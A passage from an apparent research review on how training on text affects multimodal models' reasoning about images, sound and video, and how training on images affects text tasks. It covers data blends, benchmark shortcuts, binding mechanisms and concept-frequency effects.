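To apply these findings, Han and colleagues looked for a mix of training text that would improve vision without harming performance on text. They trained 11 models on 50 billion tokens each, gradually replacing web pages and literature with code, mathematics and academic writing. The average score on vision benchmarks rose from 32.4% to 33.4%, while accuracy on text benchmarks fell from 53.0% to 52.1%. The increase was not perfectly steady, but a trend across 11 models is harder to attribute to chance than a difference between two.

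They then chose two of these blends for a much larger test. The language blend, which had done best on text, was 50% web pages, 20% code and 20% literature. The balanced blend was 40% web pages, 35% code, 10% mathematics and only 2% literature. The rest of each blend was encyclopedia text and academic writing, plus a little mathematics in the language blend. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of each blend, which took about 32 days per model on 128 processors. They also used larger sets of captions and instructions for the later stages.

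| Pretraining text | General | Knowledge | Reading | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language blend | 46.9% | 28.4% | 21.5% | 46.3% | 37.3% |
| Balanced blend | 49.6% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 46.6% | 38.6% |

The balanced blend did best in every benchmark group, which confirms that the choice of text can still matter at this scale. But the theory predicts that extra code and mathematics should mainly improve the reasoning groups, and those gained least. Vision-centric scores rose by only 0.3 points and knowledge scores by 0.7, while general and reading scores, which reflect perception, rose by more than 2 points each. Weighted by the number of benchmarks in each group, the perception gains account for about four-fifths of the overall improvement.

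A simpler explanation is that the balanced blend produced a better language model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 7.49, compared with 8.72 for the language blend, and it was slightly more accurate on text benchmarks. It had lagged behind the language blend until about 600 billion tokens into training. The result therefore agrees with Ruthardt and colleagues' finding that better language models are usually better for vision, but it provides little evidence that reasoning text has a special effect on visual reasoning. Some of the difference could also be luck, because each blend was used to train only one model.

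### Questions that do not need the picture

A model can score well on a picture benchmark without using the picture, so higher scores after training on science text may only mean that the model has become better at guessing the answers to science questions. *Cambrian-1* (2024), whose benchmark groups Han and colleagues adopted, compared models' scores with and without pictures. The difference was less than 5% on ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, the four benchmarks that make up Han and colleagues' knowledge group.

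The vision-centric group has a similar problem. Three of its five tests come from the CV-Bench benchmark, which Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They gave its questions to a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, which assigned the right answers an average probability of 47.3%, compared with 41.8% for uniform guessing. After the model was trained on the text of other CV-Bench questions, the average reached 60.3%. The model could exploit regularities in how people had built the test. For instance, in the questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they appeared.

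In Han and colleagues' experiment that removed fine-tuning data, the full model averaged 43.5% on vision-centric questions with the pictures available. The comparison with guessing is rough because these questions include two tests from outside CV-Bench, but the score is too low to reflect much sophisticated visual reasoning.

Han and colleagues' experiment with "blind" tuning raises the same concern. Before the usual fine-tuning on pictures, they gave both of their trillion-token models an extra round of tuning on the same kind of questions and answers, but without pictures. The table shows how many points this added to the final scores on tests with pictures.

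| Pretraining text | General | Knowledge | Reading | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language blend | +1.24 | +1.95 | −0.72 | +0.70 | +0.88 |
| Balanced blend | +1.31 | +2.23 | −1.03 | +0.73 | +0.92 |

An extra round of training without pictures thus achieved about two-thirds of the average gain from changing a trillion tokens of pretraining text. Han and colleagues suggest that the models learned the format of the task early, so later training could focus on the pictures, and that they also learned to answer some questions from background knowledge. The second effect would explain why knowledge questions gained most. A model can often work out which planet is largest without a diagram, but it needs the image to read a shop sign, and reading scores fell. This fits the research that *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reviews, in which knowledge from text often misleads models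 when they have to rely on the image. Some of the improvement may also come from the models having had more training overall.

Han and colleagues advise against blind tuning as standard practice, because it encourages models to describe pictures that nobody has given them.

Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole benefit of the balanced blend. It improved reading by 2.1 points, while blind tuning made reading worse. The gap between the two blends also barely changed when both models went through blind tuning, going from 1.32 points to 1.36. If the balanced blend had only made its model better at answering without the picture, blind tuning should have narrowed the gap, because it trains both models to do that. A more direct check would be to test the models from every blend without the pictures and see how much of the advantage of reasoning text remains.

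## Reasoning trained in text and tested on images, sound and video

Han and colleagues varied the text their models trained on before receiving any pictures. Other researchers take a finished model that already accepts images or sound, train it further on text alone, and test whether it gets better at questions about images or sound. Any improvement must come from the text, because the model receives no new pictures or recordings. If the method works, it also saves money, since written problems with checkable answers are plentiful and need much less computing power than video.

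### Written problems and pictures

In *X-REASONER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 questions in mathematics, code and science, with long worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 written mathematics problems.

The reinforcement learning used a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer receives an advantage,

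A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no answer stands out and the question has no effect. The method therefore depends on questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

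On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, the model's score rose from 38.3% to 40.4% after fine-tuning and then to 42.5% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave 40.6%.

Liu and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning separately on text-only mathematics and text-only medical exam questions to find out which kind of text transfers best.

| Training text | Medical text | Medical pictures | Mathematics text | Mathematics pictures |
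|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 57.4% | 86.0% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics | 50.7% | 58.4% | 88.8% | 28.1% |
| Medicine | 53.6% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 26.2% |

Training on mathematics text improved all four scores, while training on medical text improved three and gave the best results on both medical tests. Mathematics transferred only modestly better than medicine, although Liu and colleagues call it an "anchor" for general reasoning. Medical text raised the score on mathematics with pictures by 1.5 points, more than mathematics text raised the score on medical pictures. The model trained on mathematics also wrote answers about twice as long on mathematics with pictures and a third longer on medical pictures, so some of what transferred may be a tendency to reason at greater length.

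Like Han and colleagues' models, this one might have gained partly by getting better at answering without the picture. Liu and colleagues checked for this by hiding the pictures and removing every question that either the original or the trained model still answered correctly in all three attempts. This removed 308 of the 900 questions in MMMU, the easier benchmark that MMMU-Pro is based on. On the remaining questions from five benchmarks, the trained model still scored 2.1 to 3.2 points higher than the original. This is good evidence that it applied its reasoning to the pictures, though only for one model of one size.

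### Written questions and sound

Testing a model with and without the input also matters for audio. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images, sound and video. They then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about recordings, with and without the recordings.

| Training | Score with sound | Score without sound |
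|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 49.3% |
| Questions about recordings, with sound | 68.6% | 51.7% |
| The same questions, without sound | 65.6% | 49.2% |
| Written school science questions | 68.2% | 51.7% |

Training on text-only science questions improved the model's score almost as much as training on recordings. The text-only training raised the score by 2.3 points when the model was tested with sound and by 2.4 points without it, so the model may have become better at answering without listening. Guessing would score 25%, and before this training the model already answered about half the questions correctly without sound. Rouditchenko and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from better reasoning about the text of the questions. Training on recordings shows the same pattern.

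### Scripts in place of videos

To answer questions about a video, a model often has to combine what appears on screen with what people say, sometimes minutes apart. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni to do this using written scripts of real videos, which list the visible events, speech and other sounds in order. In a made-up example, a woman puts a red cup on a shelf, a doorbell rings ten seconds later, and the question is where the cup was when the bell rang.

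They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on worked answers to such questions, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They kept the image and sound encoders frozen, along with the mappings that connect them to the language model. For comparison, they trained another copy on real videos with sound, using the same questions for reinforcement learning but different data for fine-tuning. The table gives average scores on nine reasoning measures and five perception measures, and the training time in GPU-hours (number of GPUs multiplied by hours).

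| Training | Reasoning | Perception | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 77.4 | |
| Text: fine-tuning only | 39.9 | 73.4 | 10 |
| Text: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 76.4 | 284 |
| Video and sound: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 79.1 | 655 |
| Text as above, then a short stage with video and sound | 48.5 | 78.5 | 367 |

Text-only training produced the better reasoning score with 56.6% fewer GPU-hours. One plausible reason is that the facts are explicit in a script, so wrong answers usually come from faulty reasoning. The reward is therefore a clearer signal about reasoning than it is in video training, where the model might also have misread the video.

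Much of text-only training's lead over video training comes from one of the nine tests, in which the model writes a reply suited to a social situation and another language model grades it. Text-only training scored 79.9 on this test and video training 69.8, which is unsurprising because training on text should improve written replies. Without this test, the lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.0. The same test accounts for the whole gain in a larger model, Qwen3-Omni with 30 billion parameters, which received only the fine-tuning on text. Its average rose by 2.6 points, but would have fallen by about half a point without the test.

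The evidence for an advantage over the untrained 7-billion-parameter model is much stronger, because all nine scores rose. Three smaller models also improved, by 3.2 to 7.7 points on average.

The gain depended on the choice of text. When Cheng and colleagues used general reasoning and mathematics for both stages, the average rose to only 44.6, which was about half the gain from scripts. Following people and objects through a script is closer to what the tests require than general reasoning or mathematics is. The scripts also came from real videos, so the pictures and sound had already been put into words.

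To remove that dependence, Cheng and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, invent the scripts along with the questions and worked answers. Training on these fictional scripts raised the average to 47.5, about the same as training on real videos. Qwen3.7-Max also graded the written replies in the test of social situations, and it may have given higher marks to replies that resembled its own examples. That could not explain the whole gain of 7.7 points across nine tests, because even a perfect score on that one test would have raised the average by only 4.8.

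### The cost to perception

The perception tests include questions such as whether a sound in a video comes from the object on screen. Fine-tuning on text lowered the average score from 77.4 to 73.4, and reinforcement learning on text recovered most of that loss. The encoders and mappings were frozen, so the language model received the same information as before and must have become worse at using it.

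A short round of reinforcement learning with real videos then raised the perception score to 78.5, above its starting level, and lowered the reasoning score by only 0.9 points. This stage processed about a tenth as many input tokens as the full video version. The whole sequence took 44% fewer GPU-hours than training on video throughout, and the resulting model still scored 1.1 points higher on reasoning. Han and colleagues proposed a similar approach for pretraining, in which the model learns reasoning from text and perception from images.

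Other evidence on the loss is mixed. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on a mix of written and picture-based reasoning problems, and its score on MMStar, a general picture benchmark, fell by 1.6 points. Training that includes pictures can therefore harm perception too. But Liu and colleagues trained the same model on text alone and its MMStar score rose, even after they removed the questions it could answer without the picture. The damage probably depends on the details of the training, and in most of these results it is small enough for a short repair to be worthwhile.

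### Right facts, wrong answers

Training models to reason in text can help them with video only if some of their mistakes are mistakes of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues looked for such mistakes in nine models that accept video and sound. They wrote about 4,000 questions, each about a single fact, such as what someone is holding, and the models answered an average of 94.7% correctly. The researchers then combined facts from the questions that all nine models had answered correctly into new questions with four options. The models averaged 64.1% on questions that took two steps and 62.3% on those that took three.

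The models could evidently report each fact when asked for it, so poor perception is not the whole problem. But each question was asked separately, without the earlier answers. To work out where the cup was when the bell rang, a model has to identify the cup and the bell as relevant, find both in the video, and combine what it finds. It could fail at any of these steps. Supplying the facts in writing alongside the harder question would show how much of the shortfall is due to combining them.

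Cheng and colleagues also examined whether a model can improve its reasoning without changing its perception. For a smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model, they calculated the direction in which to move the weights to reduce its errors on the combined questions, and the corresponding direction for the single-fact questions. They then removed the part of the reasoning direction that also affects perception. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, a step of the same size should keep

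√(1 − c²)

of its original benefit. The cosine was 0.54, which gives 84%, and when they took the step, 82% of the benefit remained while perception barely changed.

They describe this as partial decoupling. It shows that training can target reasoning separately from perception, but not that the two abilities compete. The cosine between the two directions was 0.54, well above zero, and the unaltered reasoning step also improved perception. These directions came from questions about videos, not text, so the loss of perception under text-only training must have another cause.

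Printed mathematics problems allow a cleaner comparison, because a picture of a problem contains the same words as the typed version. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 500 problems in both forms. It solved 75.5% as text and 70.9% as pictures. When it first transcribed the pictures and then worked from its transcripts, it solved 76.4%. The model could read the problems and solve them, but did less well when it had to do both in one step.

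Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, traced such gaps to models writing less when the problem was a picture. Answers were 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the working. Qwen3-VL's score on school mathematics fell from 93.6% with text to 30.7% with pictures, then returned to 94.8% when it worked from its own transcription. Changing only the font moved scores by up to 47 points. Fine-tuning on the model's own written solutions, paired with pictures of the problems, closed the gap, so these models mainly had to learn to use a skill they already had.

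Text-only training may also help because it makes models more likely to write out long reasoning, and some of that tendency carries over to pictures. Lau and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on typed problems with the same training on pictures of those problems. Across four models and six tests with pictures, the typed version added 2.7 points on average and the picture version 5.8. The comparison is unfair to text, however, because they selected problems that each model solved as text but failed as pictures, and under GRPO a problem that a model reliably solves has little or no effect on training.

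Newer models still score lower when questions are shown as images instead of text, though the gap is often smaller. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% on graduate-level science questions shown as text and 77.8% when they were shown as images. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports drops of 1.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.7 points for GPT-5.2 on its own questions.

Reading print is among the easiest tasks for a vision model, so these results are weak evidence about diagrams and photographs. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things they name, and all 42 models they tested did worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. Pictures of the printed words caused a much smaller drop, which suggests that the main difficulty was recognising the things pictured. Wu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check Qwen3-VL's wrong answers to visual mathematics problems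 for signs that it had misread the picture, and it found them in 86.9% of the answers. Its verdicts matched those of people in 33 of 40 cases, so the exact figure is doubtful, but misreading was clearly common. Longer reasoning seldom corrected these errors. In one geometry problem, a model matched a side to the wrong angle and did not correct the mistake when it checked the picture again.

### Shapes on a grid

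Reasoning learned from text is of almost no use when a model cannot read the picture at all. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with puzzles that exist both as text and as images. In one puzzle, the model has to give the position of the coloured shape nearest to a target on a grid, counting steps along rows and columns. If the target is at (2, 4), a square at (3, 6) is 1 + 2 = 3 steps away and a triangle at (5, 5) is 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is (3, 6). The text version states the positions, while the image version shows the grid. In another puzzle, the model has to find the total area of shapes with labelled sides.

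They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the text versions only. The table shows accuracy on the grid puzzle.

| Model and training on text | Tested as text | Tested as an image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, supervised fine-tuning | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| 7 billion, supervised fine-tuning | 99.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 billion, reinforcement learning | 82% | 6.2% |
| 7 billion, reinforcement learning | (not stated) | 5.2% |

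After fine-tuning, the gaps were 94 and 96 points. If all grid sizes from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 were equally common, naming a random cell would be right about 4% of the time, so the models did hardly better than chance with the image. Reinforcement learning helped more on the area puzzle, where the numbers are printed on the shapes. The larger model reached 28.0% on the images, compared with 16.2% after fine-tuning, still far below its score on text.

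Training on text first still helped when Li and colleagues went on to train the smaller model on images of the grid by reinforcement learning. It reached 64.4% with the earlier text training and 49.6% without it. The way GRPO uses rewards may explain the difference. A model that already knows how to find the nearest shape will get the right answer whenever it reads the grid correctly, and the reward then reinforces that reading. If it has to learn both skills at once, it is right less often and has less to learn from. Prior text training made little difference when the image training used supervised fine-tuning instead, presumably because those examples spelled out the method.

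Li and colleagues also tested models on the combined area of a target and its nearest neighbour, after training them on the two puzzles separately. With reinforcement learning, the larger model got 81.2% right when trained and tested on text, and 31.2% when trained and tested on images. This is consistent with the diagnostic by Cheng and colleagues, in which models had the separate facts but could not reliably combine them. The image score rose to 52.8% when the model had to describe the picture in words before reasoning and was also rewarded for correct intermediate steps. The description alone did not help (28.0%), and the rewards alone gave 39.6%.

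### Why transfer depends on what the model can already read

A rough formula reconciles the gains on video with the failures on the grid. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model's score is

score = P(reads the needed facts) × P(reasons correctly, given those facts).

A model that reads the facts correctly 80% of the time and then reasons correctly 50% of the time would score 40%. If text training raised its reasoning accuracy to 62% and lowered its reading accuracy to 79%, it would score 49%, so the small loss of perception would hardly matter. But a model that reads the facts correctly only 5% of the time could score no more than 5%, even with perfect reasoning. Liu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested models on material they could mostly read, while Li and colleagues used a grid their models could barely read. This calculation omits the models' habit of answering questions about pictures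 briefly, which would make their reasoning depend on the form of the question.

In each of these experiments, the first factor came from earlier training on images or sound. Before the text-only training began, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni already had working encoders and language models trained on the encoders' output. The experiments therefore show that a model can transfer reasoning to a modality it already has, but not that training on text can give it a new one.

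Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *MATS*, built a language model that answers questions about sound after training on text alone. The system still depends on earlier audio training, because it receives sound through CLAP, a separate pair of encoders that other researchers had trained to match recordings with descriptions. CLAP gives a recording and its description similar representations, so the language model can train on representations of descriptions and later receive those of recordings.

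Developers who build an audio model from a text-only language model still need recordings. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes a strong audio model built from a text-only model without any pretraining on sound. Its developers attached an audio encoder, trained the connecting layers on audio data, and then trained the language model on a mixture of audio and text. Schnaus and colleagues connected text and image models without any matching text-image pairs, but they still needed a vision model trained on images.

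## What training on images adds to a text model

If training on text can improve a model's answers about images and sound, training on images may also improve its work on text. Images might supply information that the text lacks, or they might help the model make better use of facts that the text states but the model failed to extract. An improvement would therefore not be enough to show that the text lacked something the model needed.

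### Finding facts in a long list

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Seeing to Generalize* that vision-language models often beat their text-only counterparts at finding facts in long passages. For example, a passage might list who lives in which city and who likes which food, and the question might be where the person who likes oranges lives. The passage contains every fact needed to answer, so knowing what oranges look like should not matter. In a text-only test of this kind, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and its text-only counterpart, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.6%.

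Ready-made models differ in more than their training on images, so the researchers tried to reproduce the effect in a small transformer trained from scratch. Each item lists some coloured shapes, gives every shape a label, and asks for the label that goes with a colour. For example, the list might be "red triangle, blue circle, green star", with the labels A for the star, B for the triangle and C for the circle. The model should answer C when asked about blue.

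The researchers first trained the model on written lists of at most eight shapes. It learned to answer questions about these lists perfectly but averaged only 37.2% on longer ones. They then trained it on pictures instead of written lists, using a frozen vision encoder to turn the pictures into tokens, then on a mixture of pictures and text, and finally on text alone. These stages also used no more than eight shapes per example. The model's average on longer written lists rose to 69.5%.

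The pictures showed only what the written lists had stated, so they could not have added any facts. If they helped, it must have been by changing how the model solved the task.

### Binding by position and by identity

To answer the question about blue, a model has to bind the colour to the right shape and the shape to the right label. Buzeta and colleagues found that their models did this in two ways.

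In positional binding, the model matches items by their position in the list. Blue is in the second pair, so the model looks for the label of the shape in that pair. That shape is the circle, and its label is C. The model gets the right answer without representing "blue circle" as a unit. The method works even when the experimenters shuffle the list, because the model looks up the position each time. But a model that has only used positions one to eight has not been trained to use position fourteen.

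In symbolic binding, the model uses the identity of the items. It attaches "blue" to the circle, transfers that colour to label C, and then looks for the label attached to "blue". Some of the models transferred the shape instead of the colour. This procedure does not depend on the length of the list.

The researchers tested whether a model tracked items by position or by identity by copying internal activity from one run into another. Suppose blue is second in the original list and third in the list used for the copied run. If the copied activity encodes position, the model's answer should change to the label of the third item in the original list. If it encodes the colour, the answer should still be the label for blue. All four text-only models relied on position, while all the models with image training relied mainly on identity.

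Buzeta and colleagues think the positional shortcut fails on pictures because a shape can appear anywhere in them. The encoder produces one token for each patch of a picture, usually 196. Moving a blue circle from the top left to the bottom right moves its tokens from near the start of the sequence to near the end, but doesn't change the right answer. The model can no longer identify an item as "second in the list", so it has to match colours and shapes instead. It apparently kept using this method when it was given written lists again.

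That explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. The encoder may also have made symbolic binding easier. In text, "blue" and "circle" are separate tokens that the model has to connect, whereas a patch from a blue circle can carry both the colour and the shape. Training on pictures that always show the shapes in a fixed row, in reading order, would help to separate the explanations. If free placement is the cause, the model should go back to counting positions.

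### How much of the gain comes from the images

Pictures also make the input much longer, and that alone might help a model handle long lists. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues trained the text-only model further with 100 meaningless tokens between consecutive words in the list. The model could not attend to these tokens, but they pushed the words into later positions.

| Training | Average on longer lists |
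|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with meaningless tokens | 57.5% |
| Text, then images, then text | 69.5% |
| The same, then text with meaningless tokens | 83.6% |

The researchers conclude that longer input explains only part of the benefit. However, the rise from 37.2% to 69.5% is a poor measure of what the images did because, according to the appendix, image training started from the model that had already trained with meaningless tokens, not from the plain text-only model. The more relevant starting point is therefore 57.5%, which leaves a gain of 12 points. The standard errors on the two averages are 6.8 and 3.3 points.

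A better comparison is between the two models that finished with meaningless tokens, which scored 57.5% and 83.6%. That 26-point gap is harder to attribute to chance or input length. But before the better model received any pictures, it had also practised an extra text task, naming the shape that went with a given colour and the reverse. This is direct practice in linking shape and colour, which symbolic binding requires. A model with the same extra practice and the same amount of later training, but no pictures, would show how much the images contributed. Without that control, the experiment shows that the training sequence as a whole changed the model's method, but gives only a rough idea of which stage changed it.

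The results for larger models are consistent with an effect of training on images but have the same weakness. Buzeta and colleagues compared symbolic and positional signals in three generations of Qwen models, using a ratio that is above 1 when the symbolic signal is stronger.

| Generation | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
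| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

In all three pairs, the vision-language model had a higher ratio than its text-only counterpart. But the text-only models already favoured symbolic binding, unlike the small transformer, and their ratio rose by 0.60 between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. That rise is nearly as large as the biggest difference within a pair and several times the other two. Ordinary development can evidently change a model's method as much as adding images does.

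Training on images does not always help a model with text. Buzeta and colleagues cite research in which it made some models worse at mathematics, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that text-only Qwen3 matched human ratings of sensory words more closely than two Qwen3-VL models did.

### Removing a direction from image-trained models

A model could also use something it learned from images when it reasons about a scene that exists only in words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for this in ten models from six families. They averaged each model's internal representations of text and of images, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, v, of length 1. While the model answered text-only questions, they removed that direction from its internal activity h:

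h ← h − α(h · v)v.

With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The researchers then compared how much this harmed performance on spatial tasks and on logic tasks. In the main spatial task, "navigate", the model must say whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The logic task is evaluating true-or-false expressions, except for Qwen3-VL, where the tasks are answering questions about an arrangement of coloured objects and working out who is lying.

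| Model | Spatial task | Logic task |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, 7 billion parameters | −27.6 | +5.6 |
| Chameleon, 30 billion | −33.6 | −0.4 |
| Liquid, 7 billion | −12.8 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | −28.7 | +1.3 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | −28.7 | −7.3 |
| Emu3 | −41.6 | −20.8 |

Removing random directions affected spatial tasks much less selectively, even in Chameleon, where the researchers made each removal equally large. In every model shown, the targeted removal hurt spatial tasks more, but it sometimes hurt logic too. In BAGEL, which also generates images, it cut accuracy on school mathematics by 53.6 points.

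The navigation scores are hard to interpret. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half right. The smaller Chameleon model scored 42.0% before the removal and 14.4% after it. If the model had only lost track of where it was, its score would have risen towards 50%, so the removal must have changed how the model answers, whether or not it also changed how it reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in how a model answers affect these scores. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the same kind of removal raised the navigation score by 39.3 points in one test and lowered it by 13.4 in another.

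Their perspective-taking test avoids most of these problems. Each question has four options and asks, in effect, where something would be for a person standing in one place and facing another. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easy questions and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the hard ones. Guessing would get 25% on either set. The model still gave a complete answer almost every time, and five random directions changed its scores by at most 4 points. This is good evidence that the model relies on the direction for spatial reasoning.

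However, the direction also affects non-spatial tasks. When the same model had to track objects that someone repeatedly repainted, removing the direction cut accuracy from 100% to 79.3% after three colour changes and from 96.0% to 44.0% after twelve. In the larger Qwen3-VL, the removal cut accuracy in recalling the colours and materials in a written description from 100% to 29%.

Removing the direction also reduces spatial accuracy in text-only models, so the damage does not show that image training created it. When Zhang and colleagues took the direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, spatial accuracy fell by 18.5 points more than logic accuracy. In text-only Qwen3-8B, the corresponding gap was about 34 points, compared with 30.0 in its vision-language counterpart, although the text-only model also lost about 5 points on every task. Judging by these figures,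 most of the direction came from text training. The researchers conclude that image training strengthened and cleaned up something the Qwen text models already had.

They think image training introduced the direction in Chameleon, because removing Chameleon's direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B lowered its navigation score by only 2.0 points. This comparison is much weaker than the one between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5, which share most of their internal coordinates because the first was built on the second. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together, and a direction from one network generally has no particular meaning in another that was trained separately. LLaMA could have an equally important spatial direction somewhere else.

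Even a clear result would not show whether training on images improved the models' spatial reasoning. Removing a direction shows that a model uses it, but a model trained only on text might have solved the same problems in another way.

### Word meaning learned from images

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested what vision models learn about words when trained without captions or labels. They printed 1,481 words and names onto photographs and gave them to the models. For each word, they took the model's representation of the photograph with the word on it, subtracted its representation of the same photograph with scrambled lettering, and averaged the difference over 96 backgrounds. They then checked which words had averaged representations that were close together.

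The table shows how often a capital was among the ten nearest neighbours of its country's name in the whole vocabulary, or a synonym among those of a given word. The last column shows how often an object's printed name, such as "tiger", had photographs of that object among its ten closest matches from 1,000 categories. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, and the Qwen3 model received the words as ordinary text.

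| Model | Capital | Synonym | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest version | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion parameters | 0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| DINOv3-H | 60.0% | 6.0% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |
| CLIP-B | 55.0% | 20.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 text encoder, 8 billion | 96.7% | 74.0% | |
| Chance | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The two largest DINOv3 models had learned something about what words mean. Similar spelling does not explain this result, since Gjølbye and colleagues chose word pairs that share few letters, and a vision network with random weights scored close to chance on capitals and synonyms.

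But a model trained only on images still sees text. DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, which include signs, packaging, posters and screenshots. Little in a photograph of a street shows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but a map or a travel poster may print both names. A vision model that can tell written words apart could learn which ones occur together, much as a language model does. It could also learn from product labels which name goes with which object. The compression experiments have the reverse problem, because the web text may have contained encoded images.

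Gjølbye and colleagues do not settle where the match between words and objects comes from. It hardly changed when they rebuilt the object categories from photographs in which a detector had found no writing. That rules out writing in the test photographs, but not in the training images. The synonym results hint that the surrounding picture matters too. DINOv3-7B found synonyms for 17 of 75 concrete words and 5 of 75 abstract ones, whereas the text encoders did better on abstract words. But writing in pictures may also be mostly about concrete things, which could explain the difference. Training a model on the same images with all the writing blurred out would test this directly.

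The finding also affects how to interpret comparisons between text models and supposedly language-free vision models. Most of those comparisons used DINOv2, which showed no sign of having learned what words mean. Herbst and colleagues used DINOv3, and if theirs was one of the larger versions, a little of its similarity to language models could come from text in its training images.

### Whether better text could do the same

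In the retrieval experiment, adding meaningless tokens to the text raised the score by 20 points without any pictures. Those tokens are a crude way to vary positions, and better-designed text could probably do more. Instead of always listing colour and shape in pairs, the training text could describe the objects in sentences of different lengths, refer back to earlier ones, or give all the shapes before any of the colours. Counting pairs is about as useless for a sentence like "The star is green, and of the other two, the circle is the blue one" as it is for a picture.

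Training text has to vary in whatever feature the shortcut relies on, so varying the words alone would not be enough here. The text-only model trained with 216 colours and 216 shapes and still learned to count positions. A larger vocabulary did help Li and Webb's models, presumably because their shortcut was to memorise particular words. Adding a few longer lists might be simpler still, since Buzeta and colleagues cite evidence that a few long examples can greatly improve performance on long inputs.

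Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the irregularity of natural language already pushes large models towards symbolic binding, which would explain why the text-only Qwen models used it more than the small transformer did. They did not train a model on deliberately irregular text for as long as they trained one on images. If two such models did equally well on long lists, images would be a convenient source of variety but not the only one.

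Redesigning the training text cannot recover facts that nobody has written down, such as which of a harbour town's piers has the lighthouse. A writer could add that fact after looking at a photograph, but the information would still come from the image.

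## Rare concepts in image and text training data

A photograph of the harbour town would show which pier the lighthouse stands on, but only if the training data included it. Images expand what a model can learn, but they have their own training distribution, in which some things are common, some rare and some absent. As with text, errors on a rare subject add very little to the average loss. Adding images may therefore shift the limit set by training data without removing it. CLIP-style models, which learn to match pictures with captions, are well suited to testing this because many of them trained on public datasets whose contents researchers can count.

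### Counting concepts

CLIP can classify photographs by matching them with category names, without training on labelled examples of the task. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification, which suggests that the categories are new to the model. To check this, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

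To count golden retrievers, for example, the researchers reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and found the captions that contained both "golden" and "retriever". They also used an image-tagging program called RAM++ to identify pictures of golden retrievers, based on a description of the breed written by GPT-4. They counted a training example only if its caption and its picture both matched the concept. Captions alone would have been unreliable, since the caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of examples, depending on the dataset.

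### What each improvement costs

In all 16 of their main plots, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count),

where b is the number of points gained each time the count grows tenfold. The table shows the average accuracy of one CLIP design trained on four datasets, with concepts grouped by how often they occurred in each.

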